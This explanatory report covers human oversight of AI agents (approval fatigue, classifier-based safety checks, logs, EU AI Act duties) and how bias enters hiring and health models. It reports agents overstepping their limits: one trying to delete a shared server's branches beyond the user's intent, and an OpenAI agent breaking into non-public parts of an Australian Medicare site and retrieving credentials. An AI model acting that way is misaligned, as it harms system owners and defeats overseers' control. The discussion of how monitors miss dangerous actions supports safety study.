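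Liu and Xu would match the limits on AI to the risk of the task. They would let it decide alone on routine matters such as data entry, make proposals under human supervision on moderately risky ones such as content moderation, and play only a supporting role in high-risk ones such as surgery. But a single agent may do all three kinds of work. The recruiting agent checks whether forms are complete, ranks people and rejects them, so the company would have to assign a level of risk to each action rather than to the whole agent.

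### Approval before irreversible steps

An approval step requires a person to approve an agent's decision before it takes effect. It is most valuable when the effect cannot be reversed. For example, a recruiter can easily correct a ranking of applicants later, but cannot take back a rejection that an applicant has already read.

People can only judge a request well if it gives them the information they need. If the screen shows "Reject applicant 212? Score: 31", the recruiter can't tell whether the score is low because of a career gap. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) draws on older research into the permission screens people see when installing software, which few users read or understand. An agent's actions can be harder to judge, because the necessary information may not be part of the action. For example, an email to one applicant may look harmless until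 the recruiter learns that the agent has already offered the same interview slot to six others.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the approval request showed the agent's proposed command but not its effect on the files. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, accepting the risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session.

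Approval fatigue occurs when people receive too many requests and stop paying close attention to what they approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) attributes part of the problem to agents requiring users to check their accuracy, judge whether each step is safe and foresee its consequences, all while trying to get something done.

### Two hundred approvals a day

The recruiter can't solve the problem by being more diligent. Suppose the company uses its agent for several vacancies at once, and the agent asks the recruiter for 200 approvals a day. If a careful review takes three minutes, reviewing every request would take ten hours, which is longer than the working day. A recruiter who can spare one hour has 18 seconds for each request.

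If the agent sends only the riskiest 5 per cent of its actions for review, the recruiter gets ten requests a day and can check them all carefully in half an hour. The other 190 actions go ahead without review. Whether this is safer depends on the rule that selects the ten.

To compare the arrangements, suppose one request a day is harmful, or 20 of the 4,000 in a month of 20 working days. A careful review stops 90% of the harmful requests it covers. A hurried review stops 15%, close to the rate Anthropic measured in an experiment with software testers.

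| Arrangement | Review time per day | Harmful actions stopped in a month, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful review of all 200 requests | 10 hours | 18 |
| Hurried review of all 200 requests | 1 hour | 3 |
| Careful review of 5%, with a rule that selects 16 of the 20 harmful requests | 30 minutes | About 14 |
| Careful review of a random 5% | 30 minutes | About 1 |

A selective system can therefore stop almost five times as many harmful actions as a hurried review of everything, in half the time. But its rule for choosing what to review has to select at least four of the 20 harmful requests to do better than the hurried recruiter. If the rule is no better than chance, the company would be safer with the hurried review.

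*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same point with two imaginary safeguards. The first asks a person for approval five times, and the person reads each request carefully. The second asks hundreds of times, and by the three-hundredth harmless request the person is tired, used to clicking "approve", and lets a malicious action through. The safest number of requests is therefore lower than the maximum.

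The selection rule can also hide a problem completely. Suppose it sends the recruiter the ten rejections the agent is least certain about, which will be borderline cases. If the agent gives applicants with career gaps very low scores, their rejections won't look borderline, and the recruiter could spend half an hour every day on careful reviews without seeing any of these applicants.

A random sample of the remaining files would help with this kind of error. If career gaps affect one file in ten, a sample of ten files a day will include about one, and the recruiter may notice the pattern within a few weeks. Sampling is much less useful against rare harms. In the third arrangement in the table, the rule misses four harmful actions a month among 3,800 that nobody reviews. Checking ten extra files a day would give the company only about a one-in-five chance of finding any of the four, and only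 after they had happened.

### Rules for when the system must ask

Many developers sort an agent's actions into three groups. According to *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), the software blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends everything else to a person. The software sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. The recruiting company might forbid its agent from deleting applications, let it reorder the list freely and require it to ask before rejecting anyone. The software stops harmless actions if the categories are too coarse, but categories that are too fine take a lot of time to maintain.

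Such a rule covers only the situations its author foresaw. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) therefore combines fixed checkpoints with reviews that the software starts while the agent is running, for example when costs mount or the agent behaves unusually. If the recruiting agent normally rejects three-quarters of applicants and one day rejects nine-tenths, the software could pause it and alert the recruiter, even though no single rejection looks suspicious.

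Some newer products use a second AI model to decide which actions are too risky. Claude Code's "auto mode", for example, allows simple actions such as reading files and passes riskier ones to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each one. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it has to consult the user.

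Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code, and the agent tried to delete the copies on a shared server. A fast first filter wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6 per cent of the dangerous ones. Adding a second, slower stage reduced false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17 per cent.

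For a user with 200 requests a day, this is the difference between about 17 false alarms and fewer than one. If a person spent three minutes reviewing each alarm, those from the first filter alone would take 51 minutes a day. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions, but a company that handles more dangerous material might reasonably choose the opposite. The 17 per cent figure is uncertain because it represents about nine cases out of 52, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent.

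In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a recruiter who tells an agent to "clear the backlog" may want it to read the applications, but the instruction could also seem to permit rejecting them all. Anthropic recommends auto mode to people who would otherwise have no checks, but warns that it cannot replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

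A classifier saves the recruiter time, but it shifts some control to whoever writes its instructions. Anthropic supplies more than twenty default rules about what to block, and users can add their own. Users who never open those settings accept the developer's judgment of what is risky by default.

### How people supervise agents in practice

AI companies hold most of the data about how people supervise agents, and the best figures are about programmers. Claude Code's users accepted 93 per cent of permission requests according to Anthropic's engineering article, and 97 per cent according to its August 2026 announcement. These figures alone don't prove that users were careless, because most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, and a perfectly attentive user might have approved just as many.

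Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid software testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

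The testers added little to the classifier, catching only six of the commands it allowed, while 110 got past both. But the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own work. Anthropic also sells the product that did well. The results are strong evidence that attention declines as requests accumulate, but weaker evidence of how many dangerous commands an ordinary user would miss.

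Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but people chose their own mode, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work.

People also supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic research from February 2026 found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder. This rises to more than 40 per cent among people with at least 750 sessions, according to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises AI research. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at a rate of about 9 per cent compared with 5 per cent for new users.

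Together, these figures suggest that experienced users stop approving individual steps and instead monitor the system, stepping in when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes oversight as changing form with experience, not disappearing. Other explanations are less reassuring. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, includes Anthropic's caution that the product asks for manual approval by default, so part of the change may reflect people adjusting the settings to their preferences. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure, which suggests habit or fatigue more than growing trust.

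The interruption rate is also hard to interpret without knowing which errors people missed. Experienced users may interrupt more often because they are more alert, or because an agent with more freedom goes wrong more often. Agents also ask for help, and on complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it. This reduces how much the user has to watch, but only when the agent can detect its own uncertainty.

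More encouragingly, Anthropic's announcement reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole task, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds rather than for safety reasons, but the rejections show that people engage with a decision when it is large enough to be worth thinking about.

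At the recruiting company, the agent could show the recruiter its criteria before it ranks anyone, including how many points an applicant loses for a career gap. Questioning that criterion once would do more than refusing to approve a few of the 300 rejections that follow from it. The recruiter would still need to check some of the agent's work after reviewing its plan, because the agent may depart from the plan or apply it in an unexpected way.

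### Interrupting and undoing

Stopping an agent helps only if someone notices the problem in time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that watching an agent work can reveal mistakes early, but that agents often work faster than their users can follow. Stopping the agent must also leave the work in an orderly state. If the recruiter halts the agent after it has sent 150 of 300 rejections, the company needs to know which applicants received one.

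Developers can make control easier by making irreversible actions reversible. Recruiting software, for example, could hold every rejection for 24 hours before sending it, so that the recruiter has time to change the decision. Claude Code's auto mode already allows an agent to edit files within a project without a check, because software that stores earlier versions lets the programmer review and reverse the changes. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests should show whether the user could recover from the action, which would help people decide where to focus their attention.

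Stopping an agent or refusing an action is a fairly crude form of control. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, can instead hand an action back to a person, who can change its details or add information before it goes ahead. With such a feature, a recruiter could correct the reason for a rejection or invite the applicant to a different interview, then let the agent continue.

Some actions cannot be undone. If an applicant's employer learns about the job search, the company can apologise but cannot reverse the disclosure. For such actions, access limits and prior approval matter more than a good undo function. Even reversible mistakes go uncorrected if nobody notices them, and rejected applicants seldom know enough to complain.

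### Activity logs

A log lets people reconstruct what happened, find out who approved it and look for patterns across many decisions, but it prevents nothing by itself. For the recruiting agent, a useful entry would include the applicant's score, the criteria in force at the time, what the recruiter's screen showed and how the recruiter responded.

When approvals were given can be as informative as the approvals themselves. If the log shows that the recruiter approved 200 rejections a few seconds apart, the company has evidence that its control was nominal. A manager who counted only the approvals would conclude that human oversight had worked every time.

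Logs have to last long enough to be useful. The European Commission's *Article 26*, in the version of the EU's AI Act that preceded this summer's amendment, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. An applicant who learns after eight months that the agent penalised career gaps might find that the company has already deleted the evidence. Someone also has to read the logs, which takes time and attention, as approvals do.

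### Article 14 and the named overseer

The EU's AI Act makes several of these means legal duties for high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment. It divides the duties between the "provider", who develops a system or puts it on the market, and the "deployer", who uses it. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. Providers must build them into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

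The provider must supply the system in a form that enables the overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

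For the recruiting agent, the provider would have to explain that the score predicts what past managers would have decided, and provide a way to reverse a rejection and stop the agent. This covers most of the developer's column in the table at the start of the section. The duty concerning automation bias is weaker than the others, because a recruiter can be aware of the bias and still give in to it on the hundredth file, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment probably did.

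Article 14 mostly requires only that people be able to intervene. It goes further for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Before a deployer acts on an identification, at least two competent people must verify it separately, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. This doubles the review work, so the rule is realistic only where identifications are fairly rare.

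Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them "the necessary support". If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. In the recruiting company, the person assigned to oversight therefore needs the power to switch off the agent, even during a busy hiring season, without first persuading the manager who bought it.

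Neither article specifies how much time an overseer must have. A recruiter who handles 200 requests a day could have excellent training, full authority and a stop button, but only 18 seconds for each decision. A regulator might find that the recruiter lacks the necessary support, or cannot "duly monitor" the system as Article 14 requires, but the company could reply that it followed the provider's instructions. A written limit on the number of reviews per person would settle the matter more clearly than more training.

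These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them in July. The start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, it is now 2 August 2028. Until then, companies can adopt the same measures voluntarily, but an applicant cannot use Article 14 to make them do so.

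### Who learns what an agent has done

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Gibson (2026) explains in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* that the model was experimental and ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. During training and evaluation, the company had asked it to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The agent had trouble finding the figure, gained access to non-public parts of the service and searched technical information and source code. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen anyone's medical records.

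The agent broke in while pursuing a harmless task, so reviewing its plan beforehand would probably not have revealed a problem. Strictly limiting its internet access could have prevented the breach. OpenAI has since added network restrictions and expanded its monitoring.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages the government released in parliament. The breach took place early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. The company began that review only after another incident in July, involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI therefore had the records it needed to discover the breach, but took almost two months to find it.

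Another 29 days passed before OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It sent an email on 10 September to an address where the public can report security problems. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed on 15 September that the weakness was real. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent.

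Services Australia could not have stopped the agent or read its logs, because it didn't know the agent existed. It could repair its website, but only after someone told it about the weakness. The weakness was still there almost three months after the breach, and other intruders could have found it in the meantime.

The warning's content mattered as well as its timing. The September email said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. Later that month, the company said that the model had retrieved some. An agency that reads the first version has less reason to change its passwords. OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that it should have handled its response better.

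The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). His government plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly" or refusing independent checks of their models. In the Medicare case, a duty to report might have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email. Companies can only report incidents they know about, so to shorten the 54 days before that record, the law would also have to require them to check promptly what their agents have done.

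## How do AI systems take on bias from data and designers?

An AI system can stay within its limits, log its actions and stop when told to, and still treat groups unjustly. The recruiting agent could ask for approval before each rejection and halt on command, and it would still score career gaps as a weakness. It scores them this way because of decisions people made long before it ranked any applicants.

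*A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (Dobbe, Dean and colleagues, 2018) sorts bias into three kinds, using a scheme that Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum devised in the 1990s. Pre-existing bias is present in society and enters a system through its data. Technical bias arises when developers turn human matters into something a computer can process. Emergent bias appears only once people use the system. Most research on fairness had dealt with pre-existing bias, which Dobbe and colleagues thought too narrow because developers with clean data can still introduce bias in other ways.

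### Choosing the problem and the data

Bias can enter before there is any data, when an organisation decides what problem to solve. The company in the recruiting example wanted good team leaders, but it asked for an agent that could predict whom its managers would have hired. It could have asked why some of its past team leaders succeeded, which might have shown that career gaps were irrelevant. Similarly, developers in criminal justice often try to predict who will offend, but Dobbe and colleagues cite a proposal to use machine learning to study the causes of crime instead.

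Developers of hiring software also need records of how employees performed, but a company has these only for the people it hired. If managers turned down almost everyone with a career gap, the records contain almost no evidence that the managers were wrong. Small samples make this worse. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hiring-software company pymetrics trained its models on as few as 50 of a client's current employees. A group that made up 4 per cent of the workforce would contribute about two people to a sample of that size.

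Even complete and accurate records may reflect discrimination. In one American experiment, researchers sent employers more than 83,000 invented applications, and distinctively Black names lowered the reply rate by 2.1 percentage points. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani et al., 2026) cites this result alongside a review of more than 140 such studies in 30 countries, which found that discrimination was widespread and had changed little over time. A model trained to copy employers' decisions will learn this pattern too. Deleting names may not help, because other details, such as membership of a society for Black engineers, also reveal an applicant's race.

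### Cost as a stand-in for need

Developers often can't measure what they care about, so they train a model to predict something they can measure. In an invented example, two groups of patients are equally ill, and each patient has four chronic conditions. A health system spends $10,000 a year on each person in the first group and $7,000 on each person in the second, who live further from a clinic and see doctors less often. The health system wants to offer extra care to the patients who need it most but can't measure need directly. Its developers instead train a model to predict each patient's cost for the next year, and the health system offers extra care to everyone whose predicted cost is above $8,000.

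The model has no data on which group a patient belongs to. It uses last year's bills, which are lower in the second group, and correctly predicts costs of $10,000 for the first group and $7,000 for the second. Everyone in the first group gets extra care and nobody in the second does.

Suppose that cost also rises in proportion to illness, at $2,500 per condition in the first group and $1,750 in the second:

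| Chronic conditions | Predicted cost, first group | Predicted cost, second group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $7,500 | $5,250 |
| 4 | $10,000 | $7,000 |
| 5 | $12,500 | $8,750 |

Patients in the second group need five conditions to qualify, one more than patients in the first. Lowering the threshold to $6,500 would let in second-group patients with four conditions, but also first-group patients with only three. An auditor who compared the predictions with the actual bills would find no error.

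*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a very similar case in American hospitals, where commercial software selected patients for programmes offering extra help with complex health needs. By industry estimates, health systems applied such tools to about 200 million people a year. The study used the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software did not use race, and its predictions of cost were about equally accurate for both groups.

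Its scores were much less fair as a guide to illness. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and at that score Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including poverty, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treated Black patients. They simulated a selection that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black ones until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. In the simulation, the proportion of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

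Predicting cost made some sense, since the programme was partly meant to save money and the industry commonly did the same. To see how much the choice mattered, the researchers trained new models on the same data in the same way, changing only the outcome they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted chronic conditions. The model that predicted chronic conditions was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, but it still did reasonably well.

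This is strong evidence about the cause, because the models differed only in the outcome they predicted. The error was treating the use of care as the need for it. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a later analysis of the case, argues that a conventional validity check would have approved the software anyway, because cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use.

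### Labels, inputs and mistakes

Many outcomes in training data are labels that someone assigned, and a label can reflect the person who assigned it as much as the person it describes. Arrest records are a common measure of crime, but police make more arrests where they patrol more. The recruiting company might try to improve its agent by training it on employees' performance ratings instead of past hiring decisions. If managers rate part-time employees more harshly than their work deserves, the new agent will learn that bias instead.

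The choice of inputs can have a similar effect. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury helped to predict strokes. These have little to do with strokes, but they show that a patient uses a lot of healthcare. The model may therefore work less well for people who seldom see a doctor.

Developers also decide which mistakes to avoid. If they penalise the recruiting agent heavily for each unsuitable person it invites to interview, it will reject more applicants when its predictions are uncertain, and those predictions are likely to be least certain for people with unusual careers. Dobbe and colleagues point out that such trade-offs require a value judgement, partly because some measures of fairness conflict.

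### How designers shape a language model

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Its developers then train it to behave like a helpful assistant, a stage called post-training. They write down how it should respond, collect judgements about which answers are better, and adjust the model to give more of the preferred kind. Customers can later add their own instructions.

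Each stage involves choices about people. A developer who filters out badly spelled documents may also remove a lot of writing in dialect. The raters who compare the model's answers have their own views of what makes a good one. Suppose 100 raters compare two assessments of an applicant with a career gap, and 70 prefer the one that calls the gap a concern. Training will push the model towards that assessment, and the other 30 raters will have little influence. A group with more people who had taken career breaks might have voted the other way. The developer chooses the raters and writes their guidelines, so the bias in the result does not come only from the raters.

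Written instructions have less predictable effects. Keita and colleagues asked five models to assess the same résumés while playing two different roles. One was an ordinary recruiter who relied on "practical intuition under time pressure" and had no training in avoiding bias. The other was a senior expert who used standardised methods and had received ethics or fairness training. The expert role narrowed the gap between men's and women's estimated salaries in some models and widened it in others. A company therefore can't assume that telling a model to act like a fair-minded expert will make its assessments fair.

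### Language models that screen résumés

Researchers usually test these models by giving them two versions of the same résumé that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or gender. Results from a few years ago mostly matched familiar patterns of discrimination. University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants’ names* (2024) describes a test of three models on more than 550 real résumés. The models favored names associated with white people 85 per cent of the time and names associated with Black people 9 per cent of the time. They never favored a Black man's name over a white man's.

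More recent results often show the opposite bias. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to call an applicant for a first interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in having a distinctively Black or White name, and 13 of the models also judged pairs of men and women. The only model from 2023 favoured White and male applicants. None of the later models significantly favoured White or male applicants, and most significantly favoured Black or female applicants. The table shows the gaps for four of the models, in percentage points.

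| Model | Race gap in call rate | Gender gap in call rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.12 in favour of White names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | No clear gap | No clear gap |

Gao and colleagues think post-training explains the reversal. They suggest that early models reproduced the discrimination in their training text, later developers overcorrected, and methods have since improved. OpenAI's models fit this explanation well. They favoured White names in 2023, favoured Black names by a smaller margin in 2024, and showed no gap in 2026. But the researchers did not vary the post-training of any model, and the models differ in many other ways, including their size and training text. The study also includes only one model from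 2023, so the bias of early models is uncertain. It provides good evidence that the direction of bias has changed, but only suggestive evidence that post-training is the reason.

The reversal may also depend on what the model is asked to do. Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate a salary instead of making an interview decision. They used 2,484 résumés in twelve versions each, and all five models gave men higher estimates, by an average of 0.98 to 2.82 per cent depending on the model and role. Both studies tested a DeepSeek model, possibly in different versions. It selected women for interview more often in one study and estimated higher salaries for men in the other.

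Part of the salary gap came from wording, because the male versions described the applicant in terms such as "technical lead" and the female ones in terms such as "people manager". When the researchers gave both versions the same description, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models in the ordinary recruiter role, but in only one of four in the expert role. Most of the models were fairly old when the study appeared in November 2026, so the results may not apply to the newest ones.

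Keita and colleagues review other experiments, whose results are also mixed. In a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks, simple instructions not to discriminate failed once the prompt included realistic details about the job, and the resulting bias favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points. Another 2025 study found that a GPT model gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones, a pattern that separate averages for race and gender could hide. Models also respond to cues other than names. In 2024, researchers found that models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English.

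It is therefore no longer safe to assume that a language model will favour white men, or that a newer one will be neutral. An employer would have to test the model it uses, with its own instructions and for each decision it makes. Tests that only swap applicants' names would miss the recruiting agent's low scores for career gaps.

### Bias passed between models

Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. This lets them build a small, cheap model that behaves much like a large one. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) notes that DeepSeek used the technique for its language model, and that a student can inherit its teacher's persistent errors no matter how much data it has. If the recruiting company trained a cheaper agent on the old agent's rankings, the new agent would learn to mark down career gaps too. NIST uses the term "inherited bias" in this narrower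 sense.

Correcting bias in the teacher may not prevent it in the student. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tested eight methods of reducing a model's reliance on misleading patterns, such as the snow behind the wolves in the earlier example. The improvement often did not carry over to the student, and many students relied on such patterns more than their teachers did.

A model can also pass on a trait through training data that seem unrelated to it, which is called subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025. They told a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on those sequences. The copy then chose the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before.

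In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) found that a model can pass on a preference through ordinary sentences about unrelated subjects. They told a model to love dolphins and asked it to paraphrase statements about other things, such as microscopes. They removed any paraphrase that changed the meaning or hinted at the animal, then trained a copy of the model on 10,000 of the rest. The copy named the dolphin 19 percentage points more often than one trained on paraphrases from a model with no such instruction. The effect was almost as large when the original sentences insulted dolphins. However, it was strong for only two of the five animals they tested.

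There are good reasons to doubt that subliminal learning is a major source of bias in hiring tools, although nobody could find a prejudice that spread this way by reading the training data. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they retrained the whole model. It occurred only with LoRA, a method that uses less computing power because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. It also usually depended on using the same background instructions in training and testing. In one test, a student model that had learned to like wolves named them in 50 per cent of its answers with the training instructions, but only 13 per cent without them.

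It is unclear whether this also explains Gisler and colleagues' result, because they used OpenAI's training service and OpenAI does not disclose its method. In both studies, the teacher and student started from the same model, and the researchers tested harmless preferences rather than how the models treat social groups.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) shows why transferred bias can be difficult to test for. A teacher that favoured emerald could strengthen its student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75 per cent of 900 comparisons, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. A developer who checked a student only for the teacher's known bias could therefore miss a related one. Even so, a company that trains one hiring model on another should worry first that the teacher's scores are themselves unfair.

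### What happens in use

A system can also become biased, or more biased, after it is built. Dobbe and colleagues give an example from policing. Software sends officers to districts with many recorded crimes, the officers record more crimes there because they are present, and the software then uses the new records to send still more officers. This loop can continue regardless of the true crime rate.

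The recruiting agent could create a feedback loop that is harder to notice. It rejects people with career gaps, so few of them join the company and even fewer become team leaders. When the developers retrain it on the latest successful employees, the data seem to confirm that team leaders don't have career gaps. The company could break the loop by interviewing some low-scoring applicants and seeing how those it hires perform.

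Users also decide how to act on a score. Some of pymetrics' clients saw a recommendation for or against each applicant, while others saw three levels (red, yellow and green) or five. The same score might lead to rejection at one company and further review at another.

### One vendor and 156 employers

Bommasani and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, obtained pymetrics' records of real recommendations from December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover about 3.4 million people, who made 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how employees chosen by the client played from how random people in pymetrics' database played. On average, the models recommended 58 per cent of the applicants for a position. The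 researchers treat the rest as rejected, because employers rarely had time to look at them.

When pooled across positions, the recommendations passed the four-fifths test. The models recommended 52.5 per cent of applications from Black people and 58.3 per cent of those from White people, a ratio of 0.90. But each position is a separate competition, and averages can hide unfairness to either group. In an invented case, 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each of two jobs. A model recommends 80 Black and 60 White applicants for the warehouse job, and 40 Black and 60 White applicants for the finance job. Both groups have an overall rate of 60 per cent, but the ratio for the finance job is only 0.67.

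The researchers therefore tested each position, and counted a gap only if it failed the four-fifths test and was too large to be explained by chance. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6 per cent of the positions they could test and against Asian applicants in 5.3 per cent. These positions attracted 26 per cent of all applications from Black people and 15 per cent of those from Asian people. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most successful group for each of these positions, almost 41,000 more of their applications would have gone forward.

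This happened even though the games did not ask about race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. The true extent may be greater, because about 60 per cent of applicants did not report their race and the researchers left out positions with too little information. The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they could not say whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the team's summary for general readers, goes further and says such tools "increase racial bias", but the data can't establish that because they don't show whom the same employers would have chosen without the software.

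The study also tested an idea from *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), by several of the same researchers, that the same people may be rejected everywhere if many employers rely on the same software or data. Of those who applied for four positions, 10 per cent got no recommendation. If the four decisions were independent, the figure would be roughly 3 per cent, based on the average rejection rate of 42 per cent. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent got no recommendation. In a more careful comparison using the actual rejection rate for each position, the researchers still found significantly more people rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce.

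This is probably because the decisions were based on much of the same information. An applicant's game results stayed on file for 330 days and counted towards every application in that time, and some employers used the same model. Bommasani and colleagues also looked at the earlier experiment with 83,000 invented applications, which went to 108 large firms with no single vendor in common. In that experiment, total rejection was about as common as it would be if the firms had decided independently. The comparison supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, since the two sets of jobs and applicants differed in many ways.

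When the team had pymetrics run a sample of 939 applicants through 495 models, even the least successful applicant got a recommendation from 52 of them. But people apply for a limited range of jobs. In a more realistic simulation, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared algorithm is worse for excluded groups. In its example, 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates. If they all use the same ranking, only the bottom ten go without a job, because firms move down the list as others hire the top candidates. Ten people would also go without a job if every firm had its own ranking. A single algorithm is more likely to be biased against a particular group than many separate ones, but separate algorithms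 can combine to exclude a group in other ways.

The argument works best when employers rank people and must fill every job. It applies less well to pymetrics, whose models compared each score with a fixed pass mark. An applicant just below the mark gained nothing when stronger candidates found work elsewhere, unless an employer ran short of people and reconsidered those the software had rejected.

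## Who decides what counts as bias?

The recruiting agent rejects every applicant without a work permit, which affects some nationalities far more than others, yet few people would call this bias. It also gives low scores for career gaps, which affects one group more than another and does look like bias. Since both practices have unequal effects, the difference depends on someone's judgement that the company has a good reason to ask for a permit but no good reason to penalise a gap.

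Every test for bias depends on a judgement of this kind. *AI biases as asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) defines bias as the violation of a "symmetry standard", which requires two things to be alike in some respect. Many biases are harmless on this definition. An asymmetry becomes a problem when it misrepresents the facts, treats people unfairly or departs from the way a process ought to work. A tester therefore has to choose among several reasonable standards before measuring anything.

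### Three measures of fairness

Suppose a court uses software that scores defendants and flags some as likely to reoffend. Someone comparing two groups of defendants, A and B, could ask for at least three kinds of equality. In the formulas, P is a probability and the vertical line means "among".

- Equal selection rates: the software flags the same share of each group. P(flagged | A) = P(flagged | B).
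- Equal error rates: among people who don't reoffend, the software wrongly flags the same share of each group, and among people who do, it misses the same share. P(flagged | A, no reoffence) = P(flagged | B, no reoffence), and P(not flagged | A, reoffence) = P(not flagged | B, reoffence).
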